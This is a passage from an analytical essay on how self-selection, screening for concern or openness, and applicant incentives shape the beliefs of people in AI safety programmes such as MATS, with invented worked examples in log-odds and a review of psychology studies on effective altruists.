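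| People who build AI | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| Both groups together | 75 | 147 | 34% |

Neither group resembles the 1,000 people it came from. Combining them gives 34%, which is close to the right answer only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If half as many unworried people went into building AI, the combined figure would be 49%. In reality, the AI safety field is much smaller than the field building AI, so a poll of everyone in both would mostly reflect the builders' views. A news report that quotes one person from each side would give safety researchers far more weight than their share of the two groups.

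The builders' optimism is a reason to discount their views, but it doesn't make safety researchers' estimates more representative. Similarly, one group's self-interest doesn't validate the other's estimates, because both groups have a stake in what people believe. Safety researchers' jobs depend on people believing that AI is dangerous, and AI companies' profits depend on people believing that it is safe enough to use.

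### What should happen to people who did not choose to listen

The two views differ on what would happen if people heard the arguments without having sought them out. Trammell expected most of them to remain unpersuaded. If concern follows from understanding, they should become more concerned on average as they learn, though some, like Ines, could still understand the arguments and reject them.

Volunteers are a poor test of whether understanding the arguments leads to concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees of an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5%. The AI researchers who answered a similar question in Grace's survey had a mean estimate of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The wording and dates differed,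 but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Such an audience has little room to become more worried, and people who would have found the arguments absurd probably didn't attend.

A better test would choose people regardless of their interest in AI, randomly assign them to study either the arguments about AI risk or something unrelated, and keep track of everyone who dropped out. It would also need to check what participants understood, because a participant's estimate of the risk could rise even if they couldn't explain why. It should include the best objections too, since a skilful one-sided case can move people towards a false conclusion as well as a true one.

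The size of any change would also matter. If people's average estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 3%, the defenders would be right about the direction, but understanding the arguments would explain only a small part of why some people in the field say 50%.

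## The view that programmes should screen harder for concern

Some people in AI safety think its programmes now admit too many people who don't care much about an AI catastrophe and can't explain why anyone expects one. They want selectors to be stricter. Trammell and Bensinger disagree about how the field came to be full of worried people, but both write as if it is, which these critics doubt.

### The argument over MATS fellows

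The disagreement became public in November 2025, in the comments on Ryan Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS and now its chief executive, argued in the post that the field gives researchers too much status and people who start organisations too little. In a reply to critics, he mentioned that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years.

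Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, could hardly believe this. He thought the typical fellow had obviously become worse. By the end of the programme, he said, half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all", and their eyes glazed over when he brought up strategy. They might be better at machine learning than the early fellows, but he thought they contributed less to the field.

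Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He agreed that fellows spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than they had three years earlier, and he was glad of it. MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows showed less interest in them than in its seminars. He also pointed out that fellows' coding scores, job placements and ratings from mentors had all gone up.

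Simon Lermen, a fellow in 2023 and again in 2025, called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", because some of the 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But he believed that most were very concerned. When he polled his cohort, a significant minority had pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He guessed that quality had slipped a little. The 2023 cohort had included more people who impressed him, but also more who were plainly not up to the work.

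All three men were giving impressions, and they weren't all talking about the same thing. Habryka complained that fellows couldn't explain the risk, while Lermen offered the reassurance that they worried about it. Karl, who puts the risk at 40% but can't say how it would happen, would support both claims. The nearest thing to a measurement is older, from winter 2023–24, when MATS mentors rated each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk. A score of 5 out of 10 meant someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The median was 8, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. But the mentors had chosen these fellows themselves, and nobody asked the fellows to explain the risk.

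The rise in mentors' ratings doesn't settle the matter either, because fellows could be getting better at what their mentors wanted while knowing less about why the work might matter. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else. Kidd said this was basically correct, and he saw it as "a feature, not a bug" that more mentors cared mainly about how well a fellow could carry out research.

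All of this could happen without a mistake in admissions. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that most of those people had since taken part. A programme that keeps growing will eventually run out of such people, even if its selection criteria stay the same.

### Where people go if they don't care

The main argument for stricter screening is that a programme can't control what its alumni do. MATS, for example, works with people for a few months near the start of their careers. Companies that build advanced AI pay very well and carry a lot of prestige, so people who don't much mind whether AI goes badly will tend to go there, and their training will have made them more useful to those companies. On this argument, a programme can best influence its alumni's later work by choosing people who already want AI to go well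 and strengthening that wish. MATS said something similar in its earlier years. It worried that people without this motive might end up speeding up AI capabilities (making systems more powerful rather than safer), and that they would take places from people who had it.

A commenter on Kidd's post, who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, described the participant they had most obviously influenced. This person seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but said by the end of their conversations that they would work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

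This is only one case, and it supports stricter screening less than it might seem to. By the end of those conversations, the participant was saying what a recruiter would hope to hear, so a selector who asked about concern then would probably have accepted them.

Kidd replied that he estimated about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies. In MATS career data cited in another discussion, safety jobs outnumbered capabilities jobs eight to one. With about 80% of alumni in safety, that would mean roughly 10% in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate, though his covered only the leading companies. Either share could be tolerable, because so many more people work on capabilities than on safety that one extra safety researcher may matter more than several extra capabilities workers. One estimate from within MATS put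 the break-even point at about a hundred capabilities workers per safety researcher.

Habryka has doubts about the 22% as well. He thinks that safety researchers at the leading companies have come under pressure to understate the danger, and that a field which mostly supplies those companies with staff may be making things worse. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research. *What just happened?* goes further and argues that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is reliably good for the world. If that's right, recruits would need to be able to tell which work helps, as well as wanting to work on safety, and a programme that selects for worry won't necessarily find people who can.

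### Applicants who learn what to say

A programme that rewards concern gives people a reason to fake it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. MATS offers a stipend, housing and a respected credential, so many people could gain from sounding worried.

When Kidd brought up the falling acceptance rate, Habryka replied that this was the premise of his argument, because more applicants for each place means more people with a reason to learn what selectors like. He also feared that people who had built an identity around the field and then been rejected would work to weaken its judgement, much as he thinks pressure from inside elite universities has pushed them towards lower admission standards and grade inflation. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure like that, but that it might come with time.

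Growth in applications can do damage even if no applicant fakes concern. Completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026. Suppose, hypothetically, that each round included the same 300 people who cared about the risk, and that the screen passed 90% of them and 20% of everyone else.

| | Pass the screen | Share of them who care |
|---|---|---|
| 878 applicants | 386 | 70% |
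| 2,210 applicants | 652 | 41% |
| 2,210 applicants, after the others learn what to say and 30% of them pass | 843 | 32% |

The larger pool causes most of the fall, and the coaching causes only a little. If the programme then used coding skill alone to choose among the people who passed, and caring was unrelated to coding skill, the final cohort would have about the same mix as the group that passed. The programme would still look more selective because its acceptance rate would be lower. In reality, some of the newcomers surely cared too, so the true fall, if there was one, would be smaller.

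Another commenter pointed out that investment banks and trading firms seem to manage, though they also attract many applicants who have rehearsed their answers. But a trading firm finds out fairly soon whether a new hire makes money, while an AI safety programme may never find out whether a fellow's work reduced the chance of catastrophe. The programme therefore has much less evidence to help it correct its mistakes.

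When MIRI advertised a research fellowship for early 2026, the discussion turned to written-answer questions, which make a first screen much easier to do. A reader suggested asking just one question and stating plainly what the reviewers were looking for, so that people who happened to know already would have no advantage. That would be fairer to newcomers with no friends in the field, but it would also make it easier for applicants to imitate the answers reviewers want.

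### The case for letting mentors choose

Opponents of stricter screening think people can do good work without believing in AI risk. A researcher who replied to Lermen gave the example of software tools for alignment research, which someone indifferent to extinction could build well and a safety organisation could buy like any other service. Lermen's defenders answered that an indifferent engineer would take a better-paid job elsewhere. The researcher thought this confused indifference with greed, since people also work hard out of curiosity or pride in what they make. The defenders reasonably replied that an engineer who is curious and takes pride in solving hard problems can satisfy both motives by building more powerful AI.

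The same researcher argued that the field lacks people to carry out ideas more than it lacks ideas. Senior researchers have more promising projects than they can get through, and experiments on modern systems need complicated training setups, so technical skill matters more than it used to. Critics said that senior researchers had also had long lists of projects three years earlier, and that the field still lacked ideas likely to solve alignment. The researcher turned out to mean useful, practical ideas, and expected many small improvements rather than a solution. Much of the quarrel over recruits is about whether today's research directions are roughly adequate, so that the field needs good engineers to pursue them, or whether it needs people who can notice that they are inadequate.

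In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. It also found that AI was raising the standard that human contributors have to meet. Kidd himself expected mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge again as AI took over more of the routine experimental work, so the argument from execution may describe 2025 better than the years after it.

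MATS influences who gets in mostly by choosing mentors, who then choose the fellows. Mentors may know whom they need, but their interest is in getting this summer's project done. The researcher who had wanted to leave the choice to mentors came to accept this, and agreed that MATS might reasonably give extra weight to people likely to reduce the risk over a whole career. Another participant recalled a cohort in which between a third and a half of the projects were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. This person thought the field would now be in a meaningfully worse state if MATS had kept sending in strong engineers who lacked the knowledge to judge whether that area was useful. MATS did change course, though it's unclear whether the fellows influenced the decision.

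The researcher also supposed that MATS could select for motive with little loss of skill, because it had 100 applicants for every place. In summer 2026 it had about 18 for every offer. If one applicant in five were strongly motivated, considering only those applicants would leave between three and four per offer. MATS could still pick the best engineer among them, but from a noticeably smaller pool.

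### Four closed-book questions

Lermen proposed a test that applicants would sit without the internet or a language model. He suggested four questions:

- why an AI system trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) could come to seek power
- why training might give an AI strange preferences that nobody predicted
- why something smarter than humans would be very dangerous, "or why not"
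- why people should expect only one critical attempt at getting alignment right, "or why not"

Ines should do well on this test. The first two questions are about how something could happen, and she can explain that without thinking it likely. The other two favour a worried answer, but both include an invitation to disagree. Karl would struggle with all four. On paper, then, Lermen's questions would let through an informed sceptic and stop an uninformed believer, as a screen for openness should. Lermen also suggested asking applicants to explain a leading AI safety thinker's basic views from memory, and Ines could do that too.

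The trouble would come in marking Ines's answer to the fourth question, because she disagrees with the field about the idea behind it. The idea is that developers will at some point lose the chance to correct an AI system's bad behaviour, because a system powerful enough to take control would not let them try again. Ines expects them to correct it in time. A careful marker would check whether she had described the idea fairly and given a reason for doubting it, but a marker of the kind Cremer worried about would treat the doubt itself as a wrong answer. Programmes could test for this by giving markers equally good answers on both sides and comparing the scores.

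Lermen's questions also don't measure what matters for the steering argument. They would show whether an applicant understood the case for concern, but someone who wanted only the stipend could learn four answers in an afternoon, especially now that the questions are public. One of Lermen's critics, who favoured testing people's values, thought these questions would be easy to game.

In another passage he went further, saying that he was pessimistic about anyone who had not yet thought seriously about AI and concluded that it was existentially dangerous, and that programmes might need to select people who "already get it". Ines would fail because she has thought seriously about AI and reached a different conclusion, while Karl has the required conclusion and might talk his way in. Lermen's test is whether people can give reasons, but here he equates thinking seriously about the question with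 reaching one particular answer. A programme that adopted the test because of this remark would probably favour applicants who gave that answer.

Lermen would also have liked MATS to say on its website that AI could kill literally everyone, in the hope of putting off people who only wanted something for their CV. That might well work, but it would also put Ines off before anyone had read her answers.

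### Curiosity about intelligence

In his comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ngo, who has been a MATS mentor, said he was more interested in technical researchers who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, whether in the abstract or in neural networks. He wasn't convinced that caring about existential risk was the key thing to look for. He thought this concern was sometimes a sign of the wish to understand intelligence, but that people shouldn't confuse the two.

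By this standard he was disappointed in MATS, for reasons that had little to do with Habryka's. Most of the projects at a recent display of fellows' posters looked shallow to him, although he allowed that deep work is hard to finish in three months. He blamed the incentives, because even if a mentor wants a fellow to think, the fellow's career will gain more from a project that others can easily recognise as an achievement. For his own latest group he had chosen people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling that they had to produce something. He had spent a 2017 internship that way, writing a few blog posts, and believed it had helped him think more deeply about AI safety afterwards.

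Habryka, the sharpest critic of MATS's selection, conceded more here than anywhere else in the argument. He explained that he had been thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone, where he wants staff who are on board with the mission, so he was partly applying an employer's standard to a training programme. He felt much less strongly about the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme like MATS that aimed at an ambitious understanding of intelligence.

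Ngo has also criticised effective altruists for using "value-aligned" as a test of whom to ally with. He finds it plausible that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor later convicted of fraud, was extremely value-aligned with the movement's stated principles but lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted. Screening for concern about AI has the same gap, because it can show that someone agrees about what matters without showing how they will behave once they are in a position to act on it.

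Selecting for curiosity would treat Ines fairly, since a person can be fascinated by how minds work and put the risk at 0.5%. But the steering argument is a strong objection to it. Frontier AI companies are among the best places in the world to study intelligence, so a curious person with little fear of catastrophe has good reason to join one. Ngo's doubts about the line between alignment and capabilities weaken this objection but do not remove it, because work that is hard to classify can still make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

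### What MATS did next

MATS has since moved a little in the critics' direction. In January 2026, it advised people who mainly wanted an academic credential or a signal for their CV to reconsider applying, and listed strong motivation for a career in AI safety research among the qualities of its ideal applicant. It also hoped applicants would know about as much about the field as a BlueDot Impact course teaches, but encouraged people who didn't meet all these preferences to apply anyway. In the same round, it shortened the first application form to take one or two hours, which makes applying easier for both serious applicants and people collecting credentials.

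MATS also scored how closely each summer 2026 applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) mentions a memo in which Chris Ackerman argued for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety. For the autumn, MATS's *Autumn 2026* told applicants not to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test allowed it, and warned that MATS monitored for this. This partly matches Lermen's closed-book conditions, but does not include his questions. MATS also offered a track in strategy and forecasting, and a new one for people who want to start organisations, which Kidd had hoped more people would do.

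We don't know whether the 2025 fellows could explain the risk, though a one-hour written exercise would have been enough to find out. In September 2026 MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what its fellows go on to do. The advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's view of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". With such a record and a few written answers from each new cohort, MATS could check whether the fellows who understand the arguments, or who worry most, are the ones who stay in safety work.

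## How screening for openness can favour one conclusion

A programme that looks only for open-minded people, whatever they conclude about AI risk, can still fill up with people who expect a catastrophe, even if everyone who runs it is honest about what they want. This could happen even though the programme stays out of the argument about concern and would seem to give Ines a fair chance.

It is easier to see how far this can go with log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets us add up the force of arguments. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and its log-odds is the natural logarithm of 1/19, or about −2.9. Adding one unit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whatever the starting probability, so an argument can have the same force for someone at 1% as for someone at 40%, although it moves their percentages by very different amounts.

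| Risk estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.3 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.9 |
| 13% | about 1 to 7 | −1.9 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

All the numbers in the worked examples that follow are invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

### Graders who mistake agreement for openness

Graders have to infer openness from how well thought out an answer seems, and an answer tends to seem better thought out when the grader agrees with it. *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (Draper and Nichols, 2013) describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters crime. Both groups thought the studies that supported their view were well designed, and thoroughly criticised the studies that didn't. In later work, people with strong feelings about capital punishment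 judged opposing arguments to be especially weak. A grader who gave up another career to work on AI risk probably has strong feelings about AI risk.

Screening for openness can favour people who are worried about AI risk even when openness is precisely defined. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl counts people as open-minded towards an argument if they are willing to become less confident of their own view when every step seems compelling and they can't find a flaw. A grader using this definition would naturally look for applicants who had changed their minds. In AI safety, those are usually people who became worried, so someone who listened just as carefully and stayed unworried would have no change of mind to describe.

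One critic suggested to Fantl that willingness to keep thinking about an argument might be enough for open-mindedness. Fantl replied that a person could spend a lifetime on Zeno's arguments against motion without being willing to believe that nothing moves. He is probably right about what open-mindedness means, but the critic's milder standard would at least give a grader something to look for in Ines's answers.

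Suppose true openness is unrelated to risk estimates, but graders' ratings of openness correlate at 0.3 with applicants' risk estimates, measured in log-odds. The correlation accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings, and graders could easily miss it. The programme admits the 10% of applicants with the highest ratings. If ratings and log-odds both follow a bell curve, this group's ratings average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their log-odds therefore average 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53, standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. If the typical applicant puts the risk at 5% and the standard deviation is 1.5 units of log-odds, the typical admitted applicant is 0.79 units higher, at about 10%.

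The typical estimate doubles in this example, but individual applicants' chances of admission differ by more than that. Someone with Ines's estimate of 0.5% has about a 3% chance of admission, while someone with Karl's estimate of 40% has about a 21% chance. People who think catastrophe is more likely than not make up 2.5% of applicants but nearly 7% of those admitted.

This mistake alone would not produce a group whose typical estimate is 50%. Even a programme that admitted the tenth of applicants with the highest risk estimates would have a typical estimate of about 42%. But if a second programme made the same mistake when choosing a tenth of the first one's participants, the typical estimate would rise from 10% to about 19%.

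### Open readers with a one-sided reading list

Better grading would not help if the programme then gave open people only one side of the case. Suppose two people start by giving the danger a 2% probability, and the course material raises the log-odds by 2 for anyone who gives it full weight. The more open person does so and ends at about 13%. The other gives it a quarter of its weight and ends at about 3%. An employer who met them afterwards would see that the more open person's estimate was about four times as high, and might conclude that open-minded people tend to see the danger. If the course had included only objections of equal force, the more open person would have ended below 0.3%.

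Whether 13% is too high depends on what the course left out. If the best objections are worth −2 units, hearing them as well would have left both people at 2%, and the less open person is now closer to the right answer. If they are worth only −0.5, hearing them would have taken both people to about 8%, and the more open person is a little closer in percentage points and much closer in log-odds. A sensible reader might allow for a one-sided list, but newcomers know too little to guess well what is missing.

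People may also give extra weight to readings they have chosen for themselves. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, found that people tended to change their beliefs more in response to information they had selected. The effect held for those who had underestimated how well the vaccines worked but was not statistically significant for those who had overestimated it. Facts about vaccines are very different from arguments about future AI systems, but people who sign up for a course on AI risk have also chosen to hear about it, so a reading list might persuade them more than it would persuade people who had to read it.

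### Refusing to follow a convincing argument

The person who gave the readings a quarter of their weight may have had a good reason. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the rationalist community, describes how he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. HeGot out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be right. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what the professors said. If somebody now shows him a brilliant argument about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

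Alexander's reasoning can be expressed in terms of odds. How far a convincing case should move someone depends on how much more often true claims have such a case than false claims do. If nine in ten true claims and nine in ten false claims have one, a person who gives a claim a 5% probability should stay at 5%. If false claims have one only half as often as true claims, the person's odds should double, which raises 5% to about 9.5%. A newcomer to AI risk therefore needs some idea of how often clever people can make an equally good case for something false, as well as a view of how good this case is. Someone who has fallen for several bad ideas has some evidence of how often that happens.

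The original 2013 essay began when a friend in business complained to Alexander that he couldn't find people to hire with "the basic skill of believing arguments". Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that this would be a terrible skill for most people to have. An AI safety programme that screens for openness could easily end up selecting for the same skill. It would then admit some excellent reasoners, but also people who can be talked into anything, and it would turn away people who had sensibly learned to distrust their own reactions to arguments.

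But Alexander didn't want everyone to have this defence. He thought people without it were more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but were also the only ones who would notice when a belief that everyone else takes for granted is false. AI safety probably needed people like that when almost everyone else found the idea of AI risk absurd. He also limited his own refusal to subjects he knew little about and in which deceptive arguments were notoriously common. Disagreements about AI risk may be partly about whether it is one of those subjects.

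Fantl defends a stronger kind of refusal, arguing that someone who knows a conclusion is false also knows that any argument for it is misleading, and should sometimes disregard the argument without finding the flaw. He adds that amateurs can sometimes be safer from misleading arguments than experts. But he admits that this advice is complete only for people who can tell whether they know. Hardly anyone could claim to know that advanced AI will be safe as surely as they know that a glass contains petrol. Someone with Alexander's attitude can reasonably keep a low estimate of the risk, but the attitude doesn't entitle them to certainty.

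Ines doesn't need this defence, because she can explain her specific objection. An applicant who says, "I can't find the mistake, but I'm still at 1%," is harder to judge, because they may have thought carefully about how easily they can be fooled by arguments, or they may not have been listening.

### Balanced readings followed by selection on belief

Suppose the graders are fair and the readings are balanced, so that on average the readings leave people's log-odds unchanged. People will still differ over which arguments they find strong. Open readers will move further in both directions, because they give more weight to the arguments that impress them.

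In another invented example, everyone's estimates of the risk start centred on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 unit of log-odds. The readings shift open people's estimates by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and shift less open people's estimates a quarter as far. Afterwards, the standard deviation is about 1.8 (√(1² + 1.5²)) among open people and about 1.07 among less open people. An employer then considers only people who put the risk at 20% or more.

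| | Typical estimate | Share at 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone before the readings | 5% | 6% |
| Less open people afterwards | 5% | 7% |
| Open people afterwards | 5% | 19% |

The open people the employer considers have a typical estimate of about 40%. The employer never meets the open people who ended at about 1% or lower, although there are as many of them as there are open people who ended at 20% or higher. If half the people were open at the start, nearly three quarters of those who reach the employer are open. The programme can truthfully report that its readings were fair and that the people it sends on are unusually open-minded, but their estimates are still far above those of the group they came from.

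The typical estimates in the table are medians. The mean of open people's estimates would rise from about 7% to 12%, because estimates can move much further above 5% than below it. A programme that reported only the mean could seem to have made people more worried when it had only spread out their estimates.

The views of closed-minded people can also move further apart. In the capital punishment experiment that Draper and Nichols describe, mixed evidence left people on both sides more convinced of their original views. A 2006 study of arguments about gun control and affirmative action found the same pattern, most strongly among people who knew most about politics or already held strong views. If participants disagree more after a balanced course, they may have weighed the arguments openly, or each may have accepted only the arguments they liked.

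*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum post, argues that experts would be a biased sample even if they were all perfectly rational and shared the same values and starting assumptions. They would only need to see different evidence and choose fields by how valuable they expected the answers to be. If a field looks more valuable to people who accept its premises, those people will enter it more often. A commenter objected that, by Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, rational people who know one another's opinions should come to agree. The post's author replied that they would have to share all their beliefs faster than they formed new ones.

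This can happen even if no employer sets a cut-off at 20%. People who decide that the risk is small may choose to do something else, as in Trammell's drop-out model.

### Selection among philosophers of religion

Few studies show how specialists' beliefs changed while they studied a subject. One is De Cruz's survey, which asked 139 philosophers of religion about their beliefs and how these had changed. About 61% were theists, and 44% said their religious upbringing or identity had helped draw them to the field. Only 7% gave defending or spreading their faith as a reason.

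Most of them weren't closed-minded by their own account, since only 18% reported little or no change in their religious views. Seventeen had gone from belief to unbelief or agnosticism and 13 had gone the other way, so if all 30 had kept their original views, there would be only four more believers. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the overall balance seems to have depended mostly on who had entered the field. The evidence is limited because people volunteered for the survey through a mailing list and blogs, and it could not include anyone who had lost their faith and then left the subject.

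Some philosophers of religion also have a strong reason not to change their minds. Draper and Nichols point out that most religious philosophers at religious institutions would lose their jobs if they gave up theism, and some would risk their marriages. A philosopher who abandons a theory about how objects persist through time faces no such risks. About 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, although some of those institutions were religious mostly in name. A religious institution could hire the most open-minded philosophers it could find and still lose those whom the arguments persuaded to give up theism.

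De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection alone should make a philosopher give up a view. If a Christian learns that his upbringing led him into the subject, that doesn't show he reasons badly about it. She worries more about possibilities that nobody has explored, because hardly anyone in the field grew up with religions such as Mormonism or Jainism. Her view of self-selection seems right for someone who has studied the arguments. But self-selection matters more to someone who knows only how many specialists believe in God, because it makes that number less informative. The same distinction applies between an AI safety researcher who has studied the arguments and an outsider who relies on the field's average view.

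The outsider can't just use everyone else's average view instead. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a writer who came to theism by studying the arguments, suggests that philosophy as a whole may select for atheists, because religious students will be less likely to continue if undergraduate courses seem hostile to religion. The essay gives no figures on who leaves, but the point applies to any comparison between specialists and a wider group that people also chose to join.

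People can also use selection as a convenient excuse for ignoring experts. In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances lists it among the explanations philosophers can use to hold on to views that most specialists reject, but he argues that they also need good reason to think the explanation is true. If 99% of thousands of specialists were highly confident that someone was wrong, he thinks no realistic selection effect could explain their agreement. Similarly, a sceptic who says AI safety selects for believers needs to show that the selection is strong enough to account for the estimates people in the field give.

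### When openness corrects itself

Defenders of openness can reply that it should also make people give up a weak case. The open person who went from 2% to 13% will give full weight to objections too. If the objections are worth −2 units, both this person and the less open person at 3% will return to 2%. A field of open people should therefore eventually find out if its main argument is bad, which a field of stubborn people might never do.

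This reply works if good objections exist and reach people before anyone selects them for their beliefs. If a fellowship chooses between the two people after the course but before they read the objections, it may accept the one at 13% and lose contact with the other. People who lower their estimates also need to stay in the field, or at least still be counted. If the open person returns to 2% and leaves for another career, openness has corrected that person's mistake without lowering the average among those who remain.

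Some philosophers of religion stay in the field after changing their minds. In De Cruz's survey, 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. An atheist can spend a career studying arguments about God, and many universities will pay for it. An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe has less to offer someone who has decided that such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

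Screening for openness doesn't favour one view of the risk when the material is balanced, graders are blind to applicants' conclusions and nobody later selects for belief. Balanced material can give one side more pages. If the case for worry really is stronger, a fair reading list should make open people more worried, so a rise in their estimates of the risk isn't proof of bias. But nobody can judge whether a list is fair without some view of how strong the arguments are. A programme could ask informed sceptics to choose part of the list. It should also have everyone read both sides, because in the study of gun control and affirmative action, the most knowledgeable people chose arguments for their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

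Blind grading is hard to arrange because graders can usually infer an applicant's risk estimate from the essay, even if the programme removes the estimate itself. The programme would therefore also have to test its graders for bias.

Later selection is even harder to prevent, because much of it is self-selection. A programme can't make someone who puts the risk at 0.5% apply for a job in AI safety. But it can ask everyone who passed its openness screen for a risk estimate before and after the readings, and keep asking those who leave. If those who leave put the risk at 1% and those who stay put it at 40%, the programme should publish both figures.

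## Personal traits that predict interest before anyone is screened

Much of the self-selection into AI safety happens when people first hear about it and either want to know more or never think about it again. If the interested people are unusually open-minded, applicants will already tend to have the trait that a screen for openness selects for. If they are interested because of values they already hold, this first filter selects for those values instead, and gatekeepers never meet most of the people it removes.

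Psychologists have studied these traits mainly among effective altruists, and their results are easy to misread as results about AI. Someone can like effective altruism and think AI is fairly safe, or care a great deal about future generations and still put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%. Someone can also expect a catastrophe without caring much about people who will live thousands of years from now.

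### Who likes effective altruism

The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies to find out what kind of person is immediately drawn to effective altruism. They wrote a long list of moral statements and kept the ones that predicted whether people agreed with the movement's principles, wanted to learn more or would change career to do more good. They then gave these to Americans recruited online and found two groups of statements that a given person tended to answer alike. They made each group into a scale of six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

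The first scale measures expansive altruism, the willingness to spend one's own resources on distant strangers, future people and animals. Its statements include ones about making significant sacrifices for people the respondent will never meet and giving a lot of weight to people who will live thousands of years from now. The second measures effectiveness-focus, the readiness to choose the option that helps most, even when that feels uncomfortable or unfair. A high scorer would agree, for example, with helping a large group over a smaller one despite the unfairness.

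The two scores correlated at only 0.23 in the American sample, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Many generous people dislike choosing whom to help based on numbers, and some people who are comfortable doing so don't want to give much. Few people outside effective altruism score high on both scales.

| Group | People | Scored 5 or more on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 534 | 14% |
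| New York University undergraduates | 96 | 6% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 81% |

Some of the gap between 14% and 81% comes from how the researchers built the scales. They kept statements that predicted enthusiasm for effective altruism, so the finished scales were bound to predict it fairly well. A commenter who reanalysed the data found signs that this had exaggerated the scales' predictive power. The expansive altruism scale also includes a statement about being willing to change career to help people in need, so its correlation of 0.49 with openness to a career change is unsurprising.

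The effective altruists also answered after joining. One reader agreed with most of the statements but wasn't sure they would have agreed before getting involved. The researchers accepted that involvement probably raises scores but doubted it explained the whole difference. The other two samples don't have this problem, because hardly any of the students could say what effective altruism was.

People with ordinary scores may also care about extinction. A teaching assistant at Stanford gave the scales to 27 first-year students who had chosen a class called "Preventing Human Extinction". They averaged 4.2 for expansive altruism and 4.3 for effectiveness-focus, about the same as the New York students, and only one scored above 5 on both. The exercise was quick and informal and the sample was tiny, but the result is a reason not to equate interest in extinction with the values of effective altruism.

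### Open-mindedness at the first encounter

The 96 New York students also filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. The table gives the correlation between each trait and what the students said about effective altruism.

| Response | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus | Open-minded thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
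| Agreed with the ideas | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Wanted to learn more | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Would sign up for a newsletter | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Would read a book about it | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Would consider giving away 10% of income | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Open to changing career | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Values, particularly expansive altruism, predicted more of these responses than open-mindedness did. Caviola and colleagues suggested that how people handle evidence matters less when they first encounter effective altruism than it does later, for example when they decide which problem to prioritize. If so, open-mindedness would mostly affect people whose values had already drawn them in. AI risk is one of the problems they would then consider, so an open-minded person with other values might never reach the arguments about it.

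That conclusion rests on only 96 students, most of whom were studying business or economics. With so few people, the true correlation between open-mindedness and wanting to learn more could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. The students also rated their own open-mindedness, and most rated it fairly high. Their scores averaged 5.2 out of 7 and varied little, which makes it hard to distinguish the more open-minded students from the less open-minded ones.

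In the one clear exception, open-mindedness predicted students' openness to a career change about as well as expansive altruism did. This is a reason not to dismiss open-mindedness, since AI safety programmes hope people will change careers. But the students were about 20 years old, and few had a career to give up.

### Sympathetic students who hadn't heard of the movement

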